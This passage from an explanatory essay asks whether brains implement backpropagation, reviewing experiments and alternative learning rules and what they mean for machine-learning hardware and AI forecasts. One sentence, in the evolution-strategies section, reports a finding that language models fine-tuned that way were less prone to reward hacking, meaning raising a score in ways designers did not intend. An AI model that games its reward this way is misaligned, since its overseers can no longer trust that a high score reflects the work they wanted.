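The temporal-derivative theory represents the error as a change in activity, so researchers can test its prediction about single synapses without knowing any loss function. Jang and colleagues tested it in slices of hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, from mice 16 to 18 days old. They stimulated a neuron's incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second while injecting a weak or strong current into the neuron itself. Each burst lasted 200 milliseconds, and the rate either stayed the same or switched halfway. About half an hour after ten bursts, they measured how strongly the neuron responded to a test pulse and compared this with its response before the bursts.

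| Rate in first half → second half | Average rate | Response afterwards (1 = no change) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 → 50 | 37.5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 → 25 | 37.5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 → 25 | 25 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 → 50 | 50 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

In the first two rows, the total stimulation was the same but its order differed, and the synapses changed in opposite directions. A Hebbian rule that depends only on total stimulation cannot produce this result or the lack of strengthening in the last row.

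The data support some parts of the theory better than others. The ± figures are standard errors, and the gap between the first two rows is almost four times its standard error. The gap between a rising rate and a constant rate of 25 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so these data do not establish that a rising rate strengthens a synapse more than a constant low rate does. Neither constant condition showed a reliable change, but with this much scatter the experiment could have missed a modest strengthening.

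Even with perfect data, a slice experiment can only show what a synapse is capable of. Here an electrode changed the firing rate, but in a living brain feedback would have to change it, and in the direction that reduces the error. The team always changed activity on both sides of the synapse together, so it is not clear which side matters. The neurons also often fired more slowly than the current was meant to make them fire, which led the team to think that the synapses respond mainly to the cell's voltage. Finally, the experiment used the hippocampus, whereas the theory concerns the neocortex.

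The same type of hippocampal neuron also learns in another, well-studied way. Jang and colleagues describe how a long-lasting rise in voltage in the far dendrites can change synapses whose traces of activity persist for several seconds. Input from a neighbouring area, the entorhinal cortex, triggers these events and can carry information about cues that predict reward. This input serves as a teaching signal on a timescale far longer than 200 milliseconds, so a full account of how these neurons learn will need at least two learning rules.

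### Backpropagation against target learning

Pau Vilimelis Aceituno, Sander de Haan, Benjamin Grewe and colleagues have tried to directly test a family of algorithms that approximate backpropagation against another they call target learning, which includes predictive coding and deep feedback control.

Beumer (2025) explains the logic of the test in *Credit Assignment in Cortex*, a master's thesis that Grewe co-supervised. Under backpropagation, neurons' activity during learning is almost the same as during the original response, whereas under target learning the activity changes before the weights do, as when the hidden activity went from 0.5 to 0.793 in the predictive-coding network. Recordings of the same neurons during response and learning should therefore show either nearly the same activity twice or two clearly different patterns.

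The group first modeled a single pyramidal neuron. The model predicted that input to the apical dendrite teaches the synapses near the cell body by keeping the cell's voltage raised, and that the same input makes the cell fire faster. *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation* (de Haan, 2024) reports that recordings from layer 5 neurons in slices of mouse prefrontal cortex confirmed this. The result matters for the comparison because a teaching input that raises firing makes activity during learning differ from activity during the response.

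To study learning in living animals, the group reanalyzed recordings that Nghia Nguyen and colleagues published in 2024. In the minute after a mouse saw an image, neurons in its lateral visual cortex that had responded to the image sometimes became active again together. Early in a session, these reactivations resembled the mouse's later responses to that image more than the response it had just given. Beumer treats the reactivations as the learning phase. They had different dynamics from the original responses and predicted how those responses would change. de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025), in *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, conclude that the recorded activity matches target learning more closely than backpropagation. The group's preprint, *Challenging Backpropagation*, describes a "critical discrepancy" between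 learning in the neocortex and standard machine learning.

This is good evidence against one version of the backpropagation hypothesis, in which feedback is too weak to change what neurons do, but much weaker evidence against gradients as learning signals. Several models that approximate backpropagation also change activity during learning, including O'Reilly's theory and the error-neuron circuit of Max and colleagues when its feedback is strong. The two families of models become harder to distinguish as feedback gets stronger, so large recorded changes in activity may reflect the strength of feedback more than the learning algorithm.

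The test also depends on synapses changing during the reactivations, which nobody observed directly. Reactivations shaped later responses in much the same way whichever image the mouse had seen, and Beumer suggests that they carry a general teaching signal instead of one specific to the image. This finding fits awkwardly with the group's conclusion, because targets in most target-learning algorithms are specific to the input. Since no experimenter set a loss for these mice, it is also unclear what the changes were supposed to improve.

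### Mismatch responses in the upper layers

The best-known candidates for predictive coding's error neurons are in layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex. In 2012, Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener had mice run through a virtual environment where the scene moved as they ran. When the scene suddenly froze while the mouse kept running, many layer 2/3 neurons responded strongly.

Rebecca Jordan and Keller followed this up in 2020 by recording the voltage inside individual neurons. In layer 2/3, running and visual motion pushed the voltage in opposite directions, as a subtraction requires. Most of the cells responded to a mismatch, some with a rise in voltage and others with a fall. In the deeper layers, the two inputs seemed to add rather than subtract.

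This fits Max and colleagues' model, which puts errors in layers 2 and 3 and values in layer 5. The opposite responses in different cells would also be expected if separate populations signalled positive and negative errors. Jang and colleagues argue, however, that the main evidence for error neurons, weaker responses to expected events than to unexpected ones, could result from neurons adapting to continued input. Adaptation may well account for many of those results, but it does not easily explain why running and visual motion have opposite effects on the same cell.

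A larger problem is that a mismatch response may not be a learning signal. A frozen scene produces an error in predicting the visual input, much like the 0.6 at the output of the small network. Training the hidden neuron also requires the 0.48 signal, and Rosenbaum's trained network showed that such a signal need not look like surprise. Blocking the connections from layer 2/3 to layer 5 during training, an experiment motivated by Max and colleagues' model, would test more directly whether mismatch neurons provide learning signals.

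### A two-layer network in a fish

The clearest account of how real neurons learn across more than one layer comes from mormyrids, a family of African freshwater fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric pulses. Each pulse excites the fish's own sensors, and a brain region called the electrosensory lobe learns to cancel this predictable input so that signals from prey and other fish stand out. The loss is unusually easy to state because the learning succeeds when the output neurons don't respond to the fish's own pulse.

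In 2019, Salomon Muller, Abigail Zadina, Larry Abbott and Nathaniel Sawtell reported how the middle layer of this circuit learns. Its neurons produce dendritic spikes, which drive learning at synapses on the dendrites, and axonal spikes, which carry the neuron's output to the next layer. The input that drives learning affects the two kinds of spike differently, so a neuron can learn continuously without that input masking its output, and the fish doesn't need separate phases for responding and learning.

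The circuit solves credit assignment through its wiring. Each middle-layer neuron connects to output neurons according to what it learns, not which sensory signals it responds to. A change driven by the middle neuron's own teaching signal therefore also suits the output neurons that receive its axon, so the circuit doesn't need to carry w2 backward.

This shows that a brain can usefully train a middle layer with local signals, and that compartments within a cell can separate learning from signalling. It is less encouraging as a model for cortex, because the fish always has the same thing to learn, so evolution could build the right connections in advance. When an experimenter has just connected a mouse's neurons to a screen at random, the mouse cannot rely on inherited wiring to determine which of them should fire less.

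### Could recordings identify a learning rule?

O'Reilly considers the case for backpropagation settled, but still calls for much more experimental work to tell its possible implementations apart. Whether such experiments can succeed depends on how much the implementations differ in ways that experimenters can observe.

Suppose an experimenter could measure both weights in the small network exactly but did not know the learning rate. Only the directions and ratio of the weight changes would then help identify the learning rule. The table gives the ratio of the change in w1 to the change in w2 for five rules, each starting from the usual weights.

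| Rule | Target 1 | Target 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | both rise, 1.6 | both fall, 1.6 |
| Feedback alignment, B = 0.3 | both rise, 0.6 | both fall, 0.6 |
| Predictive coding, settled | both rise, 1.0 | both fall, 2.6 |
| Target propagation | both rise, 2.5 | both fall, 2.5 |
| Hebb's rule | both rise, 2.5 | both rise, 2.5 |

With a target of 1, Hebb's rule and target propagation change the weights in exactly the same proportions, although Hebb's rule doesn't use the target. With a target of 0, these two rules are easy to tell apart, but predictive coding becomes hard to distinguish from target propagation. Separating all five rules requires both conditions. Experimenters therefore learn most by controlling the target, which is why a task like Francioni and colleagues' is so valuable.

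In 2020, Aran Nayebi, Sanjana Srivastava, Surya Ganguli and Daniel Yamins studied the question on a larger scale in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*. They trained many artificial networks with four learning rules, varying the architecture, the task and the settings. The rules were gradient descent with momentum and Adam, which apply backpropagation's gradients in different ways, feedback alignment, and a method that learns its feedback weights. To imitate a neuroscience experiment, they recorded summary statistics during training, such as the average and spread of the activities in each layer. They then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from those statistics.

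The classifiers could tell the learning rules apart, even in architectures they had not been trained on and with data from only part of the networks' training. Statistics of the activities were more robust than statistics of the weights when the simulated recordings were noisy or covered only some of the neurons. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that recordings from several hundred neurons, repeated at wide intervals during learning, could be enough to identify a learning rule. This is encouraging because physiologists can record activity on that scale but cannot yet track the strengths of thousands of synapses in a learning animal.

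Applying this method to a brain would be much harder. In the simulations, the learning rule caused nearly all the change, whereas Hennig and colleagues found that arousal and other unrelated processes may cause most of the change in a monkey's neural activity during learning. Different brain areas may follow different rules, and a single synapse may follow more than one. A classifier can also choose only among the rules it was trained on. Nayebi and colleagues did not include predictive coding, target propagation or temporal-derivative learning, so their classifier would still assign one of its four labels to a cortex that used any of these.

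## What the objection means for machine-learning design

An engineer doesn't have to wait for neuroscientists to identify the cortex's learning rule, because an ordinary computer can look up w2 and everything else that backpropagation needs. To get from "brains cannot measure it" to "machines should not use it", a critic needs a different argument:

1. Brains learn without exact error gradients.
2. Machines that learned under the same limit would be more efficient, better at learning continually, or more general.
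3. So machines should learn without exact error gradients.

Premise 2 has to be true of the learning rule specifically. Brains also differ from computers in their hardware, the structure they have at birth and the data they receive, and any of these could explain an advantage.

In the blog post *Brains don't backprop*, fchaubard defends a strong version of the argument, claiming that backpropagation uses too much memory, makes continual learning impossible, and computes gradients too exact to be useful. The post recommends methods that try random changes and keep what works.

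The builders of leading models have not taken this advice. They use gradients from backpropagation to train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a collection of trillions of pieces, and again to fine-tune it, mostly with reinforcement learning. O'Reilly calls gradient descent "the effectively universal standard" for such models.

### Efficiency

The human brain uses about as much power as a lightbulb, as Riaz (2026) notes in *Scientific American*. Training a leading language model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, each using several hundred watts.

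The backward pass can explain very little of this gap in power, which is a factor of many thousands. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so an equally good learning rule without one would roughly halve the computation.

The usefulness of a local learning rule depends partly on the hardware. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the inefficiency of current systems to the separation of memory from processing, which forces a computer to move every weight between the two. A synapse stores its weight where it uses it. A local learning rule would help a chip built the same way, but it would help an ordinary graphics processor much less. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that graphics processors are designed for large, dense blocks of arithmetic, and that sparse local updates usually leave much of their capacity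 unused.

Training also takes up only 10 to 15% of a network's working life, according to estimates cited in *How to train an optical neural network* (Spall, Guo and Lvovsky, 2025). If its share of the energy were similar, a learning rule that used no energy would save 15% at most. The larger saving would come from hardware that uses less energy to run the trained network, whatever method trained it.

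### Continual learning and generality

People keep learning for decades with little of the catastrophic forgetting that Grossberg criticized in backpropagation. Etter's (2025) blog post *The brain as a blueprint* lists the separation of training from use among the ways backpropagation differs from learning in brains, and compares it to an oven that ruins the brownies unless someone takes them out at exactly the right moment.

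The evidence that backpropagation causes forgetting is weak. A network trained with a fully local rule that followed the same gradient would forget too, and Scott and Frank's rule led to much less forgetting even though it started from ordinary error signals. Momeni and colleagues describe other remedies that don't change the learning rule, such as freezing some weights and adding new ones for new categories.

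Some evidence points the other way. When Song and colleagues alternated training between two sets of clothing images, predictive coding forgot less than backpropagation. But the networks were small, and the advantage seems to come from settling rather than locality. A computer could use settling without limiting weight updates to information a synapse can sense.

The case for generality is mostly historical. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) argued that neuroscience deserved more investment because it had long driven progress in AI. The paper's 27 contributors included Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and several researchers who proposed learning theories covered in earlier sections. Etter's examples of this influence are the artificial neuron, the nonlinear activation function, depth, and convolutional networks, which borrow from the visual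 system.

All of these are features of the forward computation. They show that brains are a good source of architectures, but engineers trained every one of them with backpropagation. Etter adds that many attempts to copy the brain have failed, often because we understand so little about its computations. This may be true, but if we credit successes to imitation and blame failures only on our ignorance of the brain, no result could count against imitation.

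David Sussillo, one of the 27, has worked at Google Brain, Meta Reality Labs and Stanford. The introduction to his October 2026 interview, The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), describes neuroscience and AI as having diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports a citation analysis that found a real and growing link between the fields. But citations cannot show whether the useful ideas concern learning rules, and the most successful borrowings so far have not been about learning rules.

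### Hardware with weights that nobody can read

The objection does apply to physical neural networks, in which light, electric current or sound does the arithmetic. The weights are properties of the device, such as the transparency of an optical element. Engineers may not know them exactly, because parts vary, detectors add noise, and temperature slightly changes how the device behaves. Backpropagation needs the exact weights and the slope of each nonlinear step, which are unavailable here.

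Most engineers avoid the problem by training a simulation of the device, called a digital twin, and copying the trained weights to the device. Suppose someone builds the small network as an optical device, and the real w2 is always 0.1 lower than its setting. Training the twin sets w1 to about 0.91 and w2 to about 1.10, which multiply to 1, but the device computes 0.91 × 1.00 = 0.91. Training doesn't correct this error because it never uses the device's output.

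Physics-aware training uses the device for the forward pass and the twin for the backward pass. At the starting settings, the device's w2 is 0.7, so its output is 0.35 and the measured error is 0.65. The twin multiplies this error by its own w2, 0.8, and gives the hidden neuron a signal of 0.52, while the correct value is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455. The signal is 14% too large but has the right sign, and learning continues until the device's output reaches 1.

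This is the weight transport problem again, with the twin's 0.8 acting as the feedback weight. The solution also resembles feedback alignment, since Momeni and colleagues say that the twin's gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction. Unlike feedback alignment, this method needs someone outside the device to measure it and build the twin. The review by Momeni and colleagues cites an optical network with 10,000 adjustable parameters as an example of what the method can train.

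Some hardware can send errors backward through the same weights that carry signals forward, which a synapse cannot do. Light passes through many materials equally well in both directions, so an error of 0.6 sent backward as light along a path that multiplies signals by 0.8 arrives as 0.48, without a separate copy of the weight. Grids of electrical resistors have the same property. The optical method requires a network that loses no light, or loses it evenly, and detectors that measure light inside the device without absorbing much of it. Most demonstrations also compute the nonlinear steps and their slopes on an ordinary computer, which uses up some of the energy saved.

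Other approaches avoid the backward pass:

- Equilibrium propagation suits devices that naturally settle into a state of low energy. A version on a D-Wave quantum annealer matched software on MNIST, but it needed external memory to hold the first state while the second one formed.
- Direct feedback alignment needs no copies of the weights, but it still needs some knowledge of the activation function.
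- Random perturbation needs no knowledge of the device at all, but the number of trials grows with the number of parameters.

Momeni and colleagues estimate that letting physics compute the gradient could cut the energy used in training by a factor of 10,000 compared with graphics processors. That is a much stronger reason to explore alternatives than any resemblance to the brain. But the estimate is a projection, and the *Nature* version of their review, *Training of physical neural networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and Scellier, 2025), describes the field as still confined to small laboratory demonstrations. No training method for physical networks has yet matched the scale and performance of backpropagation on digital ones.

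### Memory, and layers that wait

Storing activities until the backward pass reaches them is a difficulty for the brain, and it also costs engineers money on digital hardware. The memory required grows with the depth of the network and the length of the sequences it processes. One blog post estimates from rental prices that an extra gigabyte of fast memory costs about 18 times as much as an extra trillion operations per second.

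Engineers can reduce this memory use by doing more computation. With 100 layers, a program can save the activities of every tenth layer and recompute the rest, ten layers at a time, during the backward pass. It then holds about 20 layers' activities instead of 100, but does roughly one extra forward pass. So memory is a real constraint, but it does not force anyone to abandon exact gradients.

The second difficulty is that early layers must wait to update their weights. The first layer of a 100-layer network finishes its forward computation almost at once, but it cannot change its weights until the signal has gone up through the other 99 layers and back down. If the layers run on different processors, engineers have to keep the early processors busy with other examples.

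Layer-local losses address both problems by giving each layer, or each block of layers, its own score to improve. In the small network, the hidden neuron could have its own output with a weight of 0.6, trained to predict the same target. That output would predict 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, with an error of 0.7, so the hidden neuron's signal would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 would rise by 0.042, compared with 0.048 under backpropagation, and the update would not have to wait for y. The rule still multiplies an error by the strength of another synapse, so a brain using it would still face the weight transport problem, but over a shorter distance.

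The drawback is that an early layer may learn to do its own task well and discard information that later layers could have used. Even so, several groups have matched ordinary training on tasks with up to 100 categories, according to a review by Momeni and colleagues. In one experiment the review cites, splitting a network into three blocks reduced memory use by a factor of 2.8. In the largest well-known test, Shoaib Siddiqui, Stéphane Deny and colleagues trained the four main blocks of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, separately and without labels, using backpropagation only within each block. A simple classifier on top then got 70.5% of ImageNet images right, compared with 71.6% after ordinary training.

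### Forward-Forward and mortal computation

In 2022, Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which removes the backward pass. It runs the network forward twice, once on real data and once on false data, such as an image of a 7 with the label 3. Each layer has a "goodness", for example the sum of its squared activities, and learns to make its goodness high for real data and low for false data. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and chooses the one with the highest total goodness.

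In the small network, the hidden neuron's goodness is 0.5² = 0.25, and it changes with w1 at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × 1, twice the product of the two activities. So a synapse follows Hebb's rule on real data and the reverse on false data, with the change scaled by how far the layer's goodness is from a threshold. Every layer has to rescale its activities before passing them on, or the next layer could distinguish real from false data by the size of the activities without learning anything.

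A network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, trained with Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, reached 1.36% error on MNIST after 60 passes through the data. Backpropagation got a similar result in about 20 passes. Hinton thought forward-forward was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful, and proposed it as a model of cortex and as a way to train low-power analog hardware.

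The same paper introduced "mortal computation". An ordinary neural network is immortal in the sense that anyone can copy its weights to another machine and get the same network. Hinton suggested giving this up. If a network learns to use the quirks of one particular device, it can run on cheap, imprecise parts at very low power, but its weights are useless on any other device and are lost when that device fails. Brains are mortal in the same sense. The major disadvantage is that a company can make a million copies of a network trained on digital hardware, but would have to train each analog device separately.

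Hardware groups took up the proposal. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation-free training of deep physical neural networks*, compared the two forward passes by the angle between their activities, which removed the rescaling step that is hard to build in hardware. They trained networks that compute with sound waves, microwaves and light to classify vowels and images, and the training did not require a detailed model of the device.

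### Learning from a score alone

Some tasks return a single number and no gradient, even on a digital computer. For example, a program can check whether a language model's solution to a puzzle is right, but the check is not differentiable.

Reinforcement learning handles this by combining trial and error with backpropagation. The model writes several answers, and the training program scores them. Backpropagation computes the weight changes that would make each answer more likely, and the program scales those changes by how far the answer's score was above or below average. Trial and error happens only at the outputs, an arrangement Marblestone and colleagues thought sensible for brains.

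The noise now comes from the number of choices in an answer. A long answer contains thousands of words, and the score doesn't identify which ones mattered. One theoretical analysis found that the difficulty can grow with the fourth power of the length, so doubling the length could multiply it by 16.

Evolution strategies apply the trial and error to the weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights this way, with no backward pass. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added a different set of random noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on the task. The update was

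change in weights = α × (1/30) × Σₙ Zₙ εₙ

where α is the learning rate, εₙ is the noise in copy n, and Zₙ is how many standard deviations its score was above or below the average.

The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, one way to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that some of the models solved. The reinforcement-learning column shows the best of the three versions tested.

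| Model | Before fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The comparison favoured reinforcement learning in one respect, because Qiu and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout.

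This result is surprising given that one trial of node perturbation with 1,000 neurons produced an update 88 degrees from the best direction. If scores change in proportion to the noise, 30 trials with 8 billion weights give an update within a hundredth of a degree of perpendicular to the best direction. Almost all of the change is random, so the method can work only if a random change of that size does very little harm. Large pretrained models may tolerate such changes because they have far more weights than any one task needs. In that case, the method depends on pretraining, which used backpropagation.

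Qiu and colleagues also report that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking, or raising the score in ways the designers did not intend. They say this is because the method improves the average score of many nearby models instead of the score of one model. A related point in the blog post is that exact gradients are too fine-grained, like measuring a coastline with a ruler.

The small network shows what averaging does. If both weights receive independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average loss is

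½ × [(1 − w1 × w2)² + σ² × (w1² + w2²) + σ⁴]

The ordinary loss is zero both at weights of 1 and 1 and at weights of 0.5 and 2. With σ = 0.1, the averaged loss is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.021 for the second, so it favours the pair that noise disturbs less. Backpropagation can produce the same useful preference if it computes the exact gradient of the loss with noise added during the forward pass. Engineers already do this when they prepare networks for imprecise analog chips.

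The result shows that methods without a backward pass can compete on large models in the situation where backpropagation is least useful. Countdown is a narrow test, though, and the result does not show that evolution strategies could train a language model from random weights.

### Local rules found by search

Researchers designed most of the rules in earlier sections by hand. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, used a program to search for rules instead. The program starts with a list of every simple product of up to four nearby quantities, such as a layer's inputs, weights and outputs. Each layer's loss is a weighted sum of these products. The program trains many copies of a small network with these losses, measures how well the copies do on the real task, and adjusts the sums. After more than 4,000 rounds, it produces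 a readable formula for each layer.

The first test used only the middle row of pixels from each MNIST digit, with signs flipped at random so that a linear method would fail. The program found its rules on the digits 0 to 4, and the researchers tested them on 5 to 9. Networks trained with the rules classified 67% of the images correctly, and networks trained with backpropagation classified 71%. Freezing the first layer at its random starting weights and training the others with backpropagation gave 63%. Setting the first layer to the main patterns of variation in the inputs, which an old form of Hebb's rule can find, gave 68%.

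With the discovered rule, the first layer learned something useful, but slightly less than it would have with a rule from the 1980s. The search for the rule also relied on backpropagation through entire training runs to determine how each sum should change.

These rules are also less local than the name suggests. One of the largest terms for the second layer multiplies the correct label, the third layer's weights and the second layer's outputs, so its gradient contains the third layer's weights, which no synapse in the second layer could sense. When the program could use only quantities from within a layer, classification got clearly worse but input reconstruction did not. This agrees with Baldi and Sadowski's argument that learning from targets requires a channel back from the output. In reconstruction, the input is the target, so every layer already has some information about the target.

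The next table lists the largest network for each alternative described above. Leading language models, by comparison, have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

| Method | Largest network | Result compared with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | 8 billion weights, pretrained with backpropagation | 61% against 51% on Countdown |
| Separate losses for blocks of layers | about 25 million | 70.5% against 71.6% on ImageNet |
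| Forward-Forward | about 14 million | similar error on MNIST, three times as many passes |
| Discovered local rules | about 56,000 | training loss of 17.1 against 5.5 on a task without labels |
| Physics-aware training | about 10,000, in optics | uses a backward pass in simulation |

Predictive coding and target propagation belong between the first and third rows, since the best related result is the ten-layer ImageNet network trained with equilibrium propagation. No one has trained a large language model from scratch with any of these methods.

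### From machines back to brains

The success of backpropagation has also led to an argument in the opposite direction, from machine learning to the brain. For decades, most researchers rejected a close link between human and machine learning. After backpropagation drove large advances in image recognition, some of them began to ask whether brains do something similar, as Axios' *Looking to AI to understand how we learn* (2019) reported. The 2020 review by Lillicrap, Hinton and their co-authors also cites these successes as a reason to take the idea seriously again.

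O'Reilly gives the most direct version, arguing that cortex must approximate backpropagation because, among algorithms that have scaled in machines, "nothing else even comes close".

Backpropagation's success in machines gives some reason to expect brains to use it, though there would be little reason if many other methods worked about equally well. Richards and Kording's argument supports a weaker conclusion without any evidence from machines, because if a system improves through small changes, those changes must at least correlate with a gradient.

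But the alternatives have failed so far partly because of the hardware available to test them. Al Mubasher and Awad invoke the "hardware lottery", the idea that a method can win because it suits the available machines. Graphics processors suit backpropagation, and a rule that needed billions of slow units changing at once could work very well in a brain and very badly on a graphics processor. O'Reilly answers that researchers have put so much work into alternatives that a better one is increasingly unlikely. This is reasonable for methods that run well on present computers, but nobody has been able to test the others at scale.

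The argument also depends on the assumption that machines and brains face the same learning problem. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and an 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so there are about 40,000 synapses for every second of experience. A leading language model has hundreds of billions of weights and trains on trillions of pieces of text, or several for each weight. A learning rule that is best when data are plentiful relative to connections need not be best when data are scarce.

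In interviews in the spring of 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton used a similar comparison to argue that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Large language models then had at most about a trillion connections, a hundredth of the brain's number, yet they contained far more factual knowledge than any one person. His second reason follows from his account of mortal computation. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then share every weight change, whereas people have to pass on what they learn through language.

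This was a big change for Hinton, who had spent decades looking for the brain's version of backpropagation. If he is right, the algorithm's success in machines is no longer evidence that brains use it, and the objection's conclusion that they don't would explain why machines can know so much. But Hinton compares knowledge per connection. People still seem to learn much more from each example, although some of this apparent speed may come from structure that evolution built in.

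### Does the answer affect when human-level AI arrives?

People who forecast AI progress have also used the question about brains. An argument from 2018 started from the observation that people outperformed machines at most tasks, with much less energy and far fewer examples. There were two possible explanations. Either machines needed only more computing power and engineering, or the brain had some "secret sauce", an algorithm that nobody had discovered. Finding out whether brains use backpropagation would help to decide between them:

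- If brains use it, evolution and engineers arrived at the same solution, the existing methods are on the right track, and human-level AI could be close.
- If brains could have used it but do not, evolution probably found something better, and human-level AI would have to wait for a conceptual advance.
- If evolution could not have produced it, the comparison shows little either way.

The second step assumes that evolution would have used backpropagation if it were both achievable and the best algorithm available. This is doubtful, since evolution can only modify what already exists. The argument also puts too much weight on one algorithm. A brain that computed gradients by settling into a stable state or through differences in activity would not run backpropagation as written, but this would not suggest that machine learning lacks some special ingredient. The relevant question is therefore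 whether brains follow a useful gradient. Even if they do, the missing ingredient could still be memory, innate structure or a way of representing knowledge.

The larger change is in the evidence. In 2018, nobody could observe how far backpropagation would go with more data and computing power, so the brain served as a proxy. Since then, models trained with backpropagation have gone from labelling images and playing board games to writing software and proving new theorems.

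Suppose a forecaster in 2018 thought there was a 50% chance that human-level AI needs a brain-like algorithm. Suppose also that proof that brains do not use backpropagation would have doubled the odds, raising the probability to 67%. If AI progress since then has cut the forecaster's odds by a factor of ten, the same proof today would raise the probability from about 9% to 17%. These numbers are invented, but such a proof would change the forecast less for any forecaster who has already learned a lot from AI progress.

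If brains turned out to use a rule that learns well from few examples, engineers could try to add it to AI systems that already work, at least on hardware that suits it. Evidence for such a rule could therefore be a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, whereas in 2018 it would have been a reason to expect it later.
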